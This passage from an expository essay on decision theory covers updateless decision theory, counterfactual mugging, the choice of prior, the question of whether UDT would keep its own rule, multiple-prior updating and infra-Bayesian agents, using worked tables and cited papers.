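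An agent that adds hypotheses late can also lose the classical guarantee that its forecasts will merge with those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide show this in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* for an agent proposed by Wenmackers and Romeijn, the open-minded Bayesian, which adds new statistical hypotheses as people think of them. The paper also offers a revised version of this agent that keeps a form of the guarantee.

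An earlier section showed that an agent never expects to gain by exchanging its prior for another. Demski points out that this assumes the agent can write out the other prior in full. Alice might think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. An ideal agent would treat Bob's beliefs as evidence and plan for everything he might turn out to believe, but a limited agent may be unable to consider every possibility. Demski imagines people who have narrowed the prior they want a machine to use to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. If the machine can find out which one they would endorse, they will want it to act on the answer, not stay updateless between the two. He thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

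This gives limited agents a way to realise that a prior is wrong. An open-minded agent that had ignored uncomputable worlds could read Dai's story about the aliens and decide that a halting oracle should have had some weight from the start. But it needs principles for deciding how much, and Macé and colleagues leave these open. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same, although a newly noticed possibility may also affect those ratios. Dai's ideal agent can't revise its prior this way, because it has already considered every hypothesis its prior allows and has no step for adding one.

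### Repeated requests and digits of pi

An updateless agent also has to decide how long to keep acting on an old prior. Demski imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that keeps paying. Each week's payment is as good a deal under the prior as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After two years, it has given up more than $10,000 because of an outcome it knew from the start had not happened. Dai thought that UDT handles this case correctly, but Demski expected many people to become uneasy as the weeks went by.

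As one alternative, Demski considers applying UDT with a prior that lags behind the evidence. With a lag of one year, the agent would base today's choices on the beliefs it held a year ago. It would pay Omega after each new toss, because a year ago it didn't know the result, but it would stop paying for an old toss once a year had passed. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, and before the toss it would want to bind itself to keep paying. Demski offers the idea mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning.

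Another suggestion, from Garrabrant and Alexander Appel (a mathematician who writes as Diffractor), is that the possible worlds should bargain with each other. In Demski's toy calculation, the agent starts with $500, Omega visits five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the world that benefits | Wealth in the world that pays | Product |
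|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This matches the intuition that some payments are reasonable but an endless series is not, though Demski admits that the argument is loose. In the world where the agent pays, it gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain there unless this trade is part of a larger agreement.

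Many people become uneasy sooner when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been 0. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. Once the agent calculates that the digit is 1, it knows that a 0 would be a mathematical contradiction and that no physical event could have made the digit 0. One reader was willing to pay after every coin toss but leaned towards never paying for a digit of pi.

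UDT1.1 gives no clear instruction here, because the agent's mathematical intuition changes as it calculates. To make the agent pay after it has worked out the digit, its designer would have to freeze its mathematical beliefs as well as its beliefs about the world. The designer would also have to decide how much mathematics the frozen prior should contain. If it contains every digit of pi, the agent never pays. If it contains very little, the agent might pay even when the bet is on the first digit. Demski finds paying more compelling for digits far along the expansion than for digits near the beginning.

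An agent whose mathematical beliefs are frozen can still use new calculations. In one reader's example, one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless agent can plan in advance to do the calculation and open the envelope it identifies as containing the $100, or to open neither if there isn't time. This works if the prior treats the calculation as reliable, but the agent keeps any mistake in the prior about which calculations to trust. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that such an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The essay also says that supporters of UDT disagree about how early the prior should be, and that the strongest version uses one from before the agent existed.

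Choosing a later prior reduces these risks, but an agent whose prior already includes the result of the toss has no reason to pay. UDT therefore needs a prior that contains enough knowledge to avoid foolish trades but not so much that the agent refuses the trades UDT was meant to make, so accuracy alone cannot determine which prior to use.

### Whether UDT would keep its own rule

The argument for UDT from self-modification is much weaker if an updateless agent would also rewrite itself. A decision theory "tiles" if agents that follow it would choose to keep following it and to build successors that do the same. Demski knows of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, and he suspects that an agent with a broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance.

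A commenter on his post argued that UDT probably does not tile if agents treat their choices as evidence, because an agent's later choice may be correlated with events that its earlier choice was not. Suppose a machine will one day be able to help a distant machine of the same kind. Helping lowers its utility by 1, and being helped raises it by 3. At that point it expects the other machine to choose as it does, so it values helping at 2 and not helping at 0. But the simpler program from which it developed treats its current decision as unrelated to what the distant machine will do. It calculates that committing never to help will leave it 1 better off whatever the other machine does, so it makes the commitment.

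Demski replied that results about tiling always require assumptions. One possible assumption is that an action is correlated with the same events as an earlier decision to guarantee that action. This extends Yudkowsky's condition that the environment should respond only to an agent's policy, not to the thoughts that produced it. The commenter called this a big assumption, and asked why a person programming a machine today should be correlated with the same things as a superintelligence making a choice a thousand years later. Demski was content to use such assumptions to check that a theory behaves sensibly in easy cases, and hoped that someone would find a more general theory that needed weaker assumptions.

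### Sets of priors

Another way to make an agent less dependent on one prior is to give it several. In the standard model, developed by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent calculates each act's expected utility under every prior in a set and picks the act whose lowest figure is highest. Such an agent can have the preferences in Ellsberg's urn example, for which dynamic consistency and separability conflict.

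Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, gave such agents the first update rules that are dynamically consistent and preserve Ellsberg's preferences. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, 40 balls are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Every prior in the set gives black a probability of 1/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12.

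| Bet pays 1 on | Lowest probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 7/12 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

The agent prefers black to red when yellow pays nothing, and red to black when yellow also pays. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every prior in the set on this, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The worst-case probability of winning is 4/9 for a bet on black and 3/7 for a bet on red, so the agent now prefers black in both problems and abandons its plan to bet on red in the second.

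Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent conditions only some of the priors, and which ones depends on the problem. When yellow pays nothing, it can keep those that give black a probability of 1/2 to 4/7. When yellow pays, it can keep those that give black 4/9 to 1/2, and a bet on red then has a better worst case than a bet on black. A single prior that gives black exactly 1/2 would work for both problems, but not if each also offers a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. The agent must then use priors that give black more than 1/2 in one problem and less than 1/2 in the other. Its beliefs after learning a fact therefore depend on which bets were available, so it gives up separability.

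Like Ghirardato's theorem, these rules compare only acts that have the same results if the evidence is false, so they do not make the agent pay Omega. They also give no weight to a world that has probability zero under every prior in the set.

### An update that keeps the other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Appel developed, is an attempt to deal with both problems. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020) starts from the observation that an agent's hypotheses will usually not include the true world, because that world contains the agent and perhaps others more powerful. Even the ideal predictor with a universal prior is missing from its own hypotheses, since running it would take a halting oracle. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the same difficulty for two players who each try to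 learn the other's strategy. A strategy that does well against every opponent a player considers may not itself be among those opponents, so at least one player may face an opponent they have ruled out.

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism can be a partial description, such as "every other bit is a 0". It covers every probability distribution that fits the description, including those that no program can compute. The agent assigns no probabilities among these distributions and plans for the worst one. The true world only has to fit the description, so a hypothesis can be true of an uncomputable world even though no hypothesis describes that world completely.

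An example from Kosoy and Appel shows that the update must be done carefully. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". Under the rule COPY, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which rule applies. The best plan by worst-case value is always to say "tails", which is worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. Matching the coin is worth 1 under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS.

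Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent discards what it would have earned on tails, either answer earns 0 in the worst case, so it has no reason to keep to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update instead keeps the value of the tails branch, which is 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
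| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general rule. Each element of the agent's set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a plan at λ times its expected utility plus b. When the agent observes E, it keeps only the part of μ inside E and changes the offset to

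b + λ × Σ μ(w) × U(w), summed over the possibilities w outside E.

It then rescales the whole set. If the set has only one element, the offset adds the same amount to every act and cannot affect the choice, so the rule reduces to conditioning. If the set has several elements, the offsets help determine which element is the worst case.

The method can also represent predictors, using what Kosoy and Appel call the Nirvana trick. The agent considers one environment for each policy that Omega might predict, and receives an infinite reward if it ever contradicts the prediction. An agent that plans for the worst can then disregard every environment in which the prediction is wrong. The table applies this to counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads, with the value of the tails branch carried over.

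| Answer after heads | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 + 5,050 = 5,050 | Infinite | 5,050 |
| Refuse | Infinite | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 |

The agent updates on heads and still pays. An earlier proof that an agent certain of heads will refuse assumed that the agent weights outcomes only by its credences after conditioning, whereas this agent also counts the value carried over from tails. This construction works only for policies that don't randomise. Kosoy and Appel concede that its infinite rewards make the mathematics ugly. A version that instead gives the highest ordinary reward forever is more elegant but covers fewer problems.

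Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which each choice stands alone. In one experiment, it chose between two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better lever also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not. The table gives the median regret, which is how much less reward an agent got than one that knew the true world would have.

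| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst protected the agent from a very bad prior, but the agent did no better than a Bayesian with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution reduced its reward. In another experiment, the agent knew only that one lever paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. It always pulled the second lever, and would have continued even if the first had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be making the first lever look attractive, but someone who thinks adversaries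 are rare would call it a failure to learn.

Theorists have also proved that such agents can learn. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study an agent whose hypotheses each allow a set of distributions after every choice. The environment may pick any distribution in the set, even in response to what the agent has done. They give the example of a robot that can describe its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions. The agent aims for the highest reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, whatever the environment picks. In one class of problems, its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

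Their method may take an impractical amount of computing. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a fast algorithm learns at the same rate. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The agent still needs a prior or some other way to choose its hypotheses. Its guarantee is only as good as the best true description among them, so it is guaranteed almost nothing if that description permits everything. Because the update preserves the plan that was best beforehand, it also preserves the influence of any Lizard World the designer gave weight to.
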